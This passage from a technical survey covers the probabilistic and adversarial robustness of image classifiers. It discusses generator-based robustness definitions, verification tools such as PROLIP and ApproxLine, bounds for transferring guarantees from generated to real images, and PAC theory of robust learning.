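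This is a probabilistic version of a Lipschitz condition. With k = 10, two inputs that are 0.05 apart should have scores that differ by at most 0.5, and a share α of close pairs may break the rule. Like the exact bound on score changes, the condition doesn't guarantee that both inputs get the same label.

Mangal and colleagues designed the condition for settings without an attacker. They argue that local robustness is too strict there, because it gives an improbable neighbour as much weight as a likely one. In their definition, y is drawn from the distribution of real inputs, so carefully designed pixel changes hardly matter unless they occur in real inputs.

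Testing the condition by sampling is difficult because close pairs can be extremely rare. For example, none of the roughly 50 million pairs of MNIST test images would count as close at an L-infinity radius of 0.1.

The 2019 paper therefore proposes a program analysis. It places two copies of the network side by side, as the exact global verifiers do, and works backwards through the layers from the pairs of outputs that break the Lipschitz rule to the pairs of inputs that produce them. The exact set of these input pairs would be too complicated, so the analysis uses a larger set that contains all of them and is made of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. It then estimates the share of pairs inside the polyhedra that are violations, using random samples weighted by how probable each pair is.

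The authors had not yet implemented this algorithm. A year later, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues explained in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* that the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of outputs, and that the analysis produces more from these as it moves back through the layers.

Their replacement, PROLIP, treats the generator and the classifier as one program that starts by drawing noise. Given a box of noise vectors, it does four things:

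1. It computes lower and upper limits for every pixel that the generator can produce from the box.
2. It computes limits for how fast each class score can change with each pixel over those images, and combines them into a Lipschitz constant.
3. It computes the largest possible distance between two of the images.
4. It computes the exact probability that two independent noise vectors both fall in the box.

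If the Lipschitz constant is at most k and the largest distance is at most r, every pair from the box is close and obeys the rule. A complete proof would collect such boxes until they cover enough probability. Unlike a sampling test, this proof would have no probability of error.

Mangal and colleagues prove that PROLIP's answer for one box is correct, but they only sketch the search for boxes and leave open how to choose them. The search stops when the boxes contain a share 1 − α of all pairs, close or not. They point out that the search may never stop, even if the claim is true. If only 20% of pairs are close, the boxes can never contain more than 20% of all pairs.

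In the experiments, this falls far short of a proof for images. The generators take 100 noise values, and the boxes extend by 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in each direction from a random point. For an MNIST classifier, the Lipschitz constants were between 11 and 18 for the smallest boxes and 115 for the others. They reached 420,000 for a small CIFAR-10 classifier and 8 × 10¹⁴ for a larger one, which is too large to be useful in practice.

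The constants stopped growing at the middle size because the pixel limits already allowed every possible image. Such a box can't pass the distance test at any useful r. Even the largest boxes typically contain only about 10⁻¹³¹ of the noise distribution's probability. Covering the noise space with separate boxes would also miss every close pair split between two neighbouring boxes, a problem that TwoSafe solves by using overlapping boxes.

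### Rare failures and attackers who search

When nobody is trying to cause errors, a low error rate may be all that matters. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some errors, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough.

The acceptable rate depends on how often the network runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 950 million a year. If each picture is a random point in its ball and the failing share is 10⁻¹⁰, one camera makes an error about once a decade, and a million cameras make about 95,000 errors a year. If the failing share is 10⁻¹⁵, a million cameras make about one error a year. The calculation also assumes that real disturbances resemble the noise in the test, and fog or dirt on the lens may not.

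An input can be robust to almost all random perturbations and still be vulnerable to an attacker, who chooses the perturbation. Consider a linear classifier with 784 inputs and weights of equal size, and let σ be the standard deviation of the change in its score when each pixel changes by a random amount of at most r. An input is robust at t = 10⁻⁵ if the right class leads by about 4.3σ, and at t = 10⁻¹⁵ if it leads by about 7.9σ, so making t ten billion times smaller less than doubles the lead required. The worst perturbation, however, changes the score by 48σ. If the lead is 8σ, an attacker needs only a sixth of the radius to change the answer, even though less than one random perturbation in 10¹⁵ over the full radius would do so.

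An attacker could also use multilevel splitting to search for errors. It needs only the network's scores, and with about 20,000 queries it can find errors that make up a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰ of a ball. Methods that use gradients often need far fewer queries.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 networks across seven data sets and 13 training methods. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The random-noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack column counts all test images.

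| Training | Accuracy | Correct under random noise, radius 0.03 | Correct under random noise, radius 0.12 | Images with at least 99% correct at radius 0.03 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
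| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.3% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 98.2% | 49.0% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The network trained with random noise correctly classifies 99.1% of noisy images and none of the attacked ones. High average accuracy under random noise therefore does not guarantee any accuracy under attack. Adversarial training and AT-PR both improve the two measures. AT-PR searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors and trains on it.

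Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But this conclusion leaves out the images that the adversarially trained network misclassifies even without noise. Multiplying the robustness rate by the accuracy gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly both with and without noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93.3% for the network trained with random noise and 83.5% for the one trained adversarially with projected gradient descent, so adversarial training is the worse choice when only mild random noise is expected. At radius 0.12, adversarial training does better, with 79.5% against 66.4%.

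A low rate can protect against an attacker if the classifier itself adds noise. Li and colleagues justify their threshold partly by pointing to randomized smoothing, in which the classifier runs on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method in 2019. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel leads to a wrong answer on a share q of the copies, then after any L2 change of size d, the share is at most

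Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ).

The same expression limits robustness in noise space, but here it helps the defender. The vote stays right as long as the share is below one half, which holds for every d below −σΦ⁻¹(q). With σ = 0.1 and q = 10⁻⁵, the L2 radius is 0.43. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network may still have errors much closer to the input. It also requires Gaussian noise, whereas Li and colleagues measured their rates with uniform noise in an L-infinity ball, so the formula can't simply use those rates.

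## How generated inputs and perturbations differ from real ones

Fijalkow and Gupta began with the property that a classifier gives the right answer for every real image and every perturbation of it. Their definition replaces the real images with images from a generator, and it perturbs the generator's noise instead of the pixels. Anyone who wants a guarantee about real images under pixel changes has to account for both replacements.

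### Noise balls and image balls

Suppose the generator G has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the noise by a distance s moves the image by at most Ls. Then G maps the noise ball of radius s around z into the image ball of radius Ls around G(z), but the generated images don't fill that ball. With 100 noise values and 784 pixels, they form a surface of at most 100 dimensions, so almost every image in the ball lies off it.

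A classifier can be perfectly robust to changes in a generator's noise input but fragile to changes in the image itself. For example, suppose a generator turns one noise value into an image with two pixels, G(z) = (z, 0), and the classifier uses only the second pixel, giving the wrong answer if that pixel exceeds 0.01. Changing the noise never changes the second pixel, so the classifier is robust to noise changes of any size. Yet raising that pixel directly by slightly more than 0.01 causes an error on every generated image.

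The reverse can happen too. Let G(z) = 100z, where the image is a single pixel on an arbitrary scale, and suppose the classifier is wrong above 250. It then fails when z exceeds 2.5, which happens 0.62% of the time. With a noise radius of 1, every z above 1.5 counts as a failure, and the rate rises to 6.7%. An image radius of 1 adds only the images between 249 and 250, and the rate rises to 0.64%.

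If a classifier is robust at G(z) with image radius r, it is robust at z with noise radius r/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the generator G. In the second example L is 100, so an image radius of 1 guarantees a noise radius of 0.01. For MNIST, Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated L at 8 to 10 for some single-digit generators, so an L2 image radius of 1.58 would guarantee a noise radius of 0.16 to 0.20, or less if their estimates are too low. A Lipschitz constant cannot convert a noise radius into an image radius, because perturbing the noise does not reach most of the image ball.

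Fijalkow and Gupta acknowledge that images generated from nearby noise vectors may be further apart than the vectors are, and they rely on the generator being continuous "almost everywhere". But continuity only ensures that sufficiently small changes in the noise have small effects on the image. A generator built from standard network layers is continuous everywhere, and so is G(z) = 100z, which multiplies every distance by 100. For a fixed noise radius, how far apart the images can be depends on how steep the generator is.

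### Where ordinary adversarial examples lie

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far ordinary adversarial examples are from the surface of realistic images. To know this surface exactly, they built a data set with a program that draws a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. The closest image was almost always the original, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the surface.

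They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the surface around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. This second result is less informative than it seems, because random noise would leave the surface in much the same way as ordinary adversarial examples do. In a space of 784 dimensions, a random direction has about 97% of its length at right angles to any given 50-dimensional subspace.

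Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the surface, using a separate generator for each class that took ten noise values as input. These errors were much harder to find, and they looked like meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail. They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. Networks trained on more images made fewer errors on new images and were also harder to attack by changing the noise values. Their robustness to pixel changes hardly depended on the amount of data, except under adversarial training.

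The isoperimetric inequality predicts the link between accuracy and robustness in noise space, and Buzhinsky and colleagues found it on other data. Ranking similar networks by their failure rates in noise space may therefore give largely the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The link also depends on the generator. It was weaker for images of clothing, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to generated errors that weren't close enough to real ones. On photographs of faces, most of the errors they found through the generator didn't look very realistic.

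### Learning perturbations from pairs of images

A noise ball could represent real disturbances better if the generator learned from examples of them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs that consist of an image x and a perturbed version of it, such as the same photograph in fog. They train a generator g(z, x) that takes the original image as well as noise, and define the perturbation set of x as

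S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ s}.

The generator g is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network maps each pair of original and perturbed images to a distribution of noise vectors, and g learns to rebuild the perturbed image from the original and a noise vector drawn from that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to the one that a third network predicts from the original image alone.

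S(x), unlike the noise ball in Fijalkow and Gupta's definition, is defined for an image, and that image can be a real photograph. A tester could sample real images, check S(x) for each, and bound the failure rate without generating any of the original images.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of whether S(x) represents the real perturbations. The first takes a real perturbed image and measures its distance to the nearest member of S(x). The second measures how probable the real perturbed image is when z is random, and they report the average distance for it. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough makes both distances small. The main step of the proof for the first test is that if the average error over Gaussian noise is m, then a ball containing a share q of the noise distribution must include a point with an error of at most m/q.

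For 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including blur and weather effects, the first distance averaged 0.005 and the second 0.029. If these are mean squared errors, which the paper gives as an example of a suitable distance, 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 per value, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. This is more than twice the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255, so a classifier could be robust throughout S(x) and still fail on a real corruption close to it.

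The table shows how several CIFAR-10 networks performed on the learned set. The three noise radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the noise vectors for real corruptions.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked, s = 2.7 | Attacked, s = 3.9 | Attacked, s = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 pixel changes | 90.8% | 74.4% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
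| Adversarial, L-infinity pixel changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from S(x) | 94.5% | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, within S(x) | 94.6% | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training against pixel changes helps at the smaller radii, but accuracy is still below 24% at the largest. The last two networks have an advantage because they trained on the same learned set that the attack searches. The last network also did better on three kinds of corruption that none of the networks had trained on, classifying 89.9% of images correctly, compared with 80.3% for the network trained on L-infinity changes.

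Neither of Wong and Kolter's tests rules out unrealistic images in S(x). A set containing every possible image would pass the first test perfectly, and the second test is an average that a few unrealistic images barely affect. An attack searches for those rare images, so some of the failures at s = 10.2 may be on images that no fog or camera would produce.

### Proofs along a path

Some real changes, such as a head turning, have only one degree of freedom. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* represents such a change by a line segment in the generator's noise space. The generator maps one end to a photograph of a face, the other end to its mirror image, and the points in between to views of the head as it turns.

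Most verifiers handle a set of generated images badly because they enclose it in a convex set. Any convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. The average of a face looking left and the same face looking right is a meaningless blur, but a proof would still have to cover it.

The paper's tool, ApproxLine, follows the segment through the generator and the classifier instead. A linear layer turns a segment into another segment, but a ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the tool cuts it there. Doing only this would be exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine therefore encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which makes the result less precise but lets the tool handle networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

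The method records what share of the original segment each piece or box represents. In the paper's worked example, a box with 60% of the segment lies entirely on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, while the remaining piece crosses it. This proves, with no error probability, that the classifier is right on at least 60% of the path.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) adjusts the generator so that different meaningful changes to an image correspond to independent directions in noise space, and the image changes continuously along each direction. All versions of an image under one such change then lie on a segment in that space, which existing verifiers can check.

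Both methods check only a path, which covers much less than a ball. A ball in the space of 100 noise values contains infinitely many segments through its centre, and proofs along a few of them don't cover the rest. A proof along a path also covers only the generator's version of a change. For example, the generator's images of a turning head may differ from what a camera would record.

### Transfer by total variation

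The second replacement concerns the images. Comparing failure rates on generated and real images requires a definition of failure that applies to both. Fijalkow and Gupta's noise-ball condition doesn't apply to real photographs, which have no noise vector. The comparisons below therefore use balls in image space. Setting the radius to zero covers global correctness.

The total variation distance Λ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set. The images on which a classifier fails are one such set, so its failure rate on real images is at most its failure rate on generated images plus Λ. If 299 checks without a failure certify a tolerance of 1% on generated images and Λ is 0.01, the certified tolerance on real images is 2%.

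The distance does more damage when the guarantee covers only confident inputs. For a sample from the wrong distribution, Blohm and colleagues prove that their bound α/p_min becomes

(α + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

The numerator grows because the real probability of an empty corner can be higher than the sample estimate by Λ, and the denominator shrinks because the real probability of a confident input can be lower by Λ. The table applies the formula to the two settings in the paper's experiments.

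| Distance Λ | α = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 (attack) | α = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 (verifier) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.1% |
| 0.005 | no guarantee | 17% |
| 0.02 | no guarantee | 75% |

The attack setting has the stricter guarantee, but the guarantee fails at a smaller distance, because a distance of 0.005 is already half of p_min. Choosing a smaller α doesn't help once Λ is larger than α.

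Any event whose probability differs between the distributions gives a lower limit on Λ. In Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments, one network correctly classified 99.90% of the MNIST test images and 97.84% of the images from a generator trained on the standard training set. The total variation distance between the two sets of labelled images is therefore at least about 0.02. Another network's accuracy fell from 99.79% to 92.82% on images from the generator trained with altered copies of the digits, which implies a distance of at least about 0.07. Wrong labels may account for part of these gaps, but they wouldn't affect the same-prediction condition that Blohm and colleagues use.

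The accuracy of a detector that classifies images as generated or real gives a lower limit on Λ. On an equal mixture of the two, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + Λ)/2. If some detector reaches 60%, Λ is at least 0.2. Λ is below 0.005 only if every possible detector is right less than 50.25% of the time. Failing to build a better detector doesn't prove that none exists, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

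### Why the distance can be 1

Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou showed in 2017 that the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated images can reach its maximum even when the images look almost exactly alike. This can happen when both kinds of image lie on low-dimensional surfaces, because the overlap typically has probability zero under both distributions unless the surfaces coincide over some region.

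If the generator is again G(z) = (z, 0) and the real images are (z, 0.02), each real image is only 0.02 from a generated one, but no image belongs to both sets, so Λ = 1. The classifier that fails when the second pixel exceeds 0.01 is right on every generated image and wrong on every real one, and no bound based on Λ could rule this out.

Digital images have finitely many brightness levels, so two surfaces may share some images after rounding, but the distance can still be very close to 1. This happens in Blohm and colleagues' experiments, which sampled noisy MNIST images and tested the guarantee on clean ones. A detector could tell the two apart almost without error by checking whether the background is exactly black, which is true of clean digits and almost never of noisy ones. The shift theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the clean images.

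Yet 211 of the 230 runs were consistent with the original guarantee, probably because the theorem's assumptions are stronger than its proof needs. The guarantee depends only on each input's robustness and confidence, and mapping images to these two numbers cannot increase the total variation distance. Noise that is obvious in the background of an image may barely affect either number.

The distance between the two distributions of robustness and confidence would be easier to measure, since it involves two numbers per image instead of 784. But measuring it requires running the oracle on real images, and a direct test needs far fewer of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of a single corner to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million real images. Testing directly that this probability is at most 0.0011 takes 2,722 images at the same confidence level, if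 none of them falls in the corner.

Other measures of distance have the same difficulty. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, the reverse of what a generator does. They fit one Gaussian distribution per class to these lists and classify a new image by the best-fitting Gaussian, allowing for how common each class is. The fit is never perfect, so they bound the effect of its errors on certified accuracy using the KL divergence, which is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the fitted density. If this divergence is at most K, the certified accuracy on the encoded data is at most √(K/2) lower than under the fitted Gaussians.

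To limit the loss to one percentage point, K must be at most 0.0002. Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 reach that value of K when their means are only 0.02 apart. If the encoded data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, K is infinite.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5. They apply the certificate to CIFAR-10 images, so the figure doesn't depend on the bound for imperfect fits. But it relies on an estimate of the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, not a proven value, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

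### Transfer by Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance W depends on how far apart images are, so the surfaces (z, 0) and (z, 0.02) are close under it. W is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing real images with generated ones that preserve both distributions. For these two surfaces, W is 0.02.

Suppose a classifier fails at a real image X with radius r under the same-prediction condition. Then some image x′ within r of X gets a different prediction from X. If X's generated partner Y is within w of X, both X and x′ are within r + w of Y. Since they get different predictions, at least one of them also differs from Y, so the classifier fails at Y with radius r + w. The only real failures this misses are those whose partner is more than w away. By Markov's inequality, the share of such pairs is at most W/w, so

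real failure rate at r ≤ generated failure rate at r + w, plus W/w.

The same argument works for the true-label condition if partners always belong to the same class, which separate generators make possible.

This bound uses robustness in image space to compensate for small errors in the generator. If the tester certifies generated images at a radius slightly larger than needed, a real image that differs slightly from the generated image it is paired with is still safe. Robustness in noise space can't compensate for these errors, because the generator may not be able to produce the real image from any noise input.

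However, keeping the bound's extra term W/w at or below 1% requires a margin w of at least 100W. If W is 0.001 in L-infinity distance, the tester has to certify generated images at a radius of at least r + 0.1. If W is above 0.01, the margin exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two images. The extra term disappears when every partner lies within w, as in the two-surface example with w = 0.02. Markov's inequality is therefore often loose, and a bound on the share of pairs more than w apart would be more useful than W.

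Estimating the Wasserstein distance W from samples works poorly for images. If the MNIST test set is split into two halves, the true W is zero because both halves come from the same distribution. But no two test images are closer than 0.33 in L-infinity distance, so every pairing between the halves has an average distance of at least 0.33, and the estimate of W is therefore at least 0.33.

The error of this estimate falls slowly as the sample grows. For data spread over a d-dimensional surface with d above 2, it typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes about 2^d times as many images, or roughly a thousand times as many for d = 10. Some generative adversarial networks use a second network, called a critic, to estimate W during training, but a critic that isn't optimal gives an estimate that is too low and can't serve as the upper bound that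 a guarantee needs.

The transfer bounds therefore give a condition that a generator would have to meet, but nobody can currently check that condition for images as precisely as a 1% certificate requires. *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models* (Zhang and Li, 2026) avoids choosing a single generator by taking the worst case over all generators with nearby parameters. The paper applies this method to investment decisions, and its guarantee assumes that one of those generators matches the real distribution exactly.

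### Wrong labels and missing images

A common defect is a generator that sometimes produces an input that doesn't match its intended label. If this happens 4% of the time, as Fijalkow and Gupta's survey suggests, even a perfect classifier has only about a 5 in a million chance of passing all 299 checks.

A noise radius makes this much worse. The noise vectors that produce wrong digits form a set of probability 4%, and every noise vector within distance s of that set counts as a failure for a perfect classifier. By the isoperimetric inequality, the failure rate at s = 1 is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.04) + 1), or 23%. If only 1% of the images are wrong, it is still at least 9%. (These figures assume that the defect is equally common in every class. If it isn't, the worst class has an even higher limit.)

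Wrong labels can also hide the classifier's errors. Suppose the generator for 1s sometimes produces a 7, and the classifier labels that image a 1. The test counts this as a correct answer. This is more likely to happen if the generator and the classifier were trained on the same mislabelled examples.

The second defect is that the generator may leave out some kinds of image, which researchers call missing modes. Suppose a certificate bounds the failure rate on generated images by α. If a share m of real images belongs to kinds the generator never produces, and it represents the others perfectly, the failure rate on real images can be as high as (1 − m)·α + m. For example, if 5% of real 7s have a crossbar and the generator produces none of them, a certified bound of 1% for generated 7s allows a failure rate of almost 6% on real ones.

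To find out what a generator misses, one can start with real images and search for a noise vector that approximately reproduces each one, as the first of Wong and Kolter's two tests suggests. If the search succeeds for 299 fresh real images, then with 95% confidence it would fail for at most 1% of real images. A poor search errs on the safe side because it makes the generator look worse than it is. This check is better than looking at generated images, which doesn't reveal what is missing, or comparing two generators trained on similar data, as Fijalkow and Gupta did, which may not reveal it either.

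This check doesn't show that the generator produces each kind of image often enough. It might draw a crossed 7 once in a million images, and a sample of 10,000 would then almost certainly contain none. If no kind of image is more than k times as common in reality as among generated images, the real failure rate is at most kα. With k = 10 and α = 0.01%, it is at most 0.1%. For rare failures, this bound can be much tighter than one based on total variation, but it requires knowing a ratio of densities.

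### Restricting inputs by density

Some generative models, such as normalising flows, can compute the probability density of an image. A normalising flow is an invertible network with as many noise values as pixels, so each image corresponds to exactly one noise vector. The image's density is calculated from the density of that vector and the factor by which the network stretches volume around it.

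Faried Abu Zaid, Daniel Neider and Mustafa Yalçıner proposed VeriFlow, a flow designed for formal verification, in 2024. Its maps between noise and images are piecewise linear, so verifiers for ReLU networks can handle them. The images whose density is above any chosen threshold also correspond to a ball in noise space. A user can therefore find the radius of the ball that matches the densest set containing 99% of the model's probability, and have a verifier check every input in that set. Limiting the check to that set addresses the objection that global verification wastes effort on images that look like static.

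The set of inputs that a flow generates from a ball is connected, because it is a continuous image of the ball. If one flow covers all ten digits, requiring local robustness at every input in this set forces the classifier to assign them all the same class, just as it does for the whole input space. To avoid this, the user needs one flow per class or a weaker property, such as robustness only at confident inputs.

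High density also doesn't guarantee realism. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A density limit may therefore admit inputs unrelated to the task.

For a proof, admitting too many inputs is less serious than leaving out real ones, and a tester can measure how many real ones are left out. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier is correct and locally robust at every input in a set S_i for class i. The tester then draws 299 new real images of that class and inverts the flow to see whether each lies in S_i. If all of them do, at most 1% of real images of that class lie outside, with 95% confidence, so at most 1% can fail. (S_i should contain well over 99% of the flow's probability, or even a perfect flow will usually fail this test.)

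This argument does not need a distance between distributions, because the flow only has to cover the real images, not reproduce their frequencies. However, it requires a complete proof over S_i. For images, S_i has as many dimensions as there are pixels and is far larger than the small boxes around single photographs that global verifiers could handle in 2026.

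## Learning a robust classifier in the PAC framework

A tester who finds a high failure rate knows that the classifier is fragile but not how to train a better one. Training a classifier with a low failure rate is a learning problem, so Valiant's definition of PAC learning applies once the failure rate replaces the ordinary error.

Learning theorists call this failure rate the robust risk. For a hypothesis h, a target c and a radius r, it is usually

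P[some x′ within r of X has h(x′) ≠ c(X)].

A class H is robustly PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough random labelled examples from any distribution, has probability at least 1 − β of outputting a hypothesis whose robust risk is at most α above the lowest in H. The attacker perturbs the inputs to the trained classifier, not the training examples.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

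The formula above compares the prediction at x′ with the original label c(X). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares this condition with the two alternatives, the same-prediction condition and the condition that x′ gets its own true label. The inputs are random strings of N bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The rules are monotone conjunctions, which are true when certain bits are all 1.

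Suppose the target requires 10 particular bits to be 1, and the learner's hypothesis requires those and 10 others. Valiant's elimination method often leaves extra conditions like these, because positive examples are rare. The hypothesis is wrong on only about one input in 1,000. The table compares its failure rates with those of a hypothesis identical to the target when an attacker can flip up to five bits. The rates are calculated from the paper's setup.

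| What counts as a failure | Hypothesis with 10 extra bits | Hypothesis equal to the target |
|---|---|---|
| h(x′) ≠ h(x), changed prediction | 2.1% | 62% |
| h(x′) ≠ c(x), original label missed | 2.1% | 62% |
| h(x′) ≠ c(x′), own label missed | 62% | 0% |

The attacker has to set all 20 bits to 1 to change the flawed hypothesis's output from no to yes, which takes ten flips on average, but can make it wrong by setting only the target's ten bits to 1, which takes five on average. The perfect hypothesis looks fragile under the first two conditions only because the true label changes along with its output.

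Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the own-label condition, as do Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. The choice presumably makes no difference for photographs and a small radius, but in theory a class can be learnable under one condition and not under the other.

Diochnos and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits robustness for bit strings, as it does in noise space. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random strings of N bits, an attacker who flips about 1.17√N bits can raise the own-label failure rate to 50%. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 flips. Keeping the failure rate at 1% against 50 flips at that length requires an ordinary error below about 0.05%, so a robust learner on this distribution must also be very accurate.

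### The adversarial VC dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, reduce robust learning under the original-label condition to ordinary learning. They change each hypothesis so that it outputs ⊥ on any input whose surrounding ball contains points that the original hypothesis labels differently. Since ⊥ always counts as an error, the robust risk of the original hypothesis equals the ordinary error of the changed one.

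The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the changed hypotheses can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it is d, a learner can pick the hypothesis in H with the fewest failures on

C·(d·ln(d/α) + ln(1/β))/α²

examples, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class.

The VC dimension of linear classifiers on N numbers is N + 1, and Cullina and colleagues prove that it stays N + 1 when an attacker can change the input by a limited amount in any of the usual norms. If the weights are scaled so that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, an example's signed distance to the boundary is a linear function of the N weights and the offset. The distances of any N + 2 examples therefore satisfy a linear equation that is the same for every classifier. This equation rules out at least one pattern of distances above and below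 r, and so at least one pattern of robust and non-robust answers.

For 28 × 28 images, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is 785 with or without an attacker. An attacker can therefore raise the error of the best linear classifier, but doesn't raise this bound on the number of examples needed to find a nearly optimal one. Robustness can still require more data for particular distributions. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for certain mixtures of two Gaussians in N dimensions, a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires at least on the order of √N/ln N examples.

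The adversarial VC dimension can also be far larger than the ordinary one. Consider rules on a grid of whole numbers that output yes at a single point and no everywhere else. Their VC dimension is 1, because no rule outputs yes at two points. Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, and take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled no. The rule with its yes at (0, 0) fails on both examples, because the attacker can move either one to that point. The rules with their yes at (0, 1) and (1, 0) fail on one example each, and the rule with its yes at (1, 1) fails on neither. These four rules produce every combination of failures on the two examples, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in N dimensions gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least N.

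### Learners that have to leave the class

Training usually adjusts the weights of a fixed network design, so the resulting classifier belongs to the class that the designer chose. A learner that always outputs a classifier from the chosen class is called proper. For ordinary PAC learning, proper learners are enough whenever the class has finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a proper learner is enough for robust learning.

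For a sample of 100, their construction uses 300 points whose balls don't overlap, all labelled yes. Each hypothesis outputs yes everywhere except at 100 flaws, which are single inputs that each lie in a different point's ball. There is one hypothesis for every choice of 100 points, and no two hypotheses share a flaw. The VC dimension is 1, because if one hypothesis outputs no at two inputs, every other hypothesis outputs yes at both.

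Suppose the distribution covers only 200 of the points, chosen at random. The hypothesis whose flaws lie in the other 100 balls then has zero robust risk. A learner with 100 examples sees only the label yes and can't tell which of the remaining points the distribution covers. A proper learner must output a hypothesis with 100 flaws. Even if it avoids every point it has seen, the distribution covers at least half of the unseen points, so on average at least 50 flaws lie in the balls around covered points. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 50/200, or 25%. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for all sample sizes to obtain a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples.

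A majority vote solves this problem easily. Because no two hypotheses share a flaw, any three of them together answer yes everywhere, and their vote has zero robust risk. The vote isn't in the class, so this learner is improper. Montasser and colleagues prove that a more elaborate vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension d. If some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk, the learner proceeds as follows:

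1. For each small group of training examples (of a size proportional to d), find a hypothesis in H that is robustly right on the group.
2. Replace every training example with all its perturbed versions. There may be infinitely many, but it is enough to keep one from each set of inputs that the hypotheses from step 1 all treat alike.
3. Use boosting, which repeatedly adds a hypothesis that does well on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the chosen hypotheses are right at every input, so their vote is robustly right on the whole sample.
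4. Thin out the vote until only a few training examples determine it. The others then act much like a test set, which is why the vote is likely to be robust on new inputs too.

The number of examples is on the order of d·d*/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the VC dimension after swapping the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is less than 2^(d+1), so a class with d = 10 has d* below 2,048. For linear classifiers, d* is only proportional to d.

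The theorem bounds the amount of data needed but not the computing time. A set of 60,000 examples contains about 10⁴¹ groups of ten, and finding a robust hypothesis for even one group can be hard.

### What random examples can't reveal

Under the own-label condition, the answer is very different. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if an attacker can flip even one bit, no class of rules on bit strings is robustly learnable for every distribution from polynomially many examples, except trivial ones. (A trivial class has at most two rules, which disagree on every input.)

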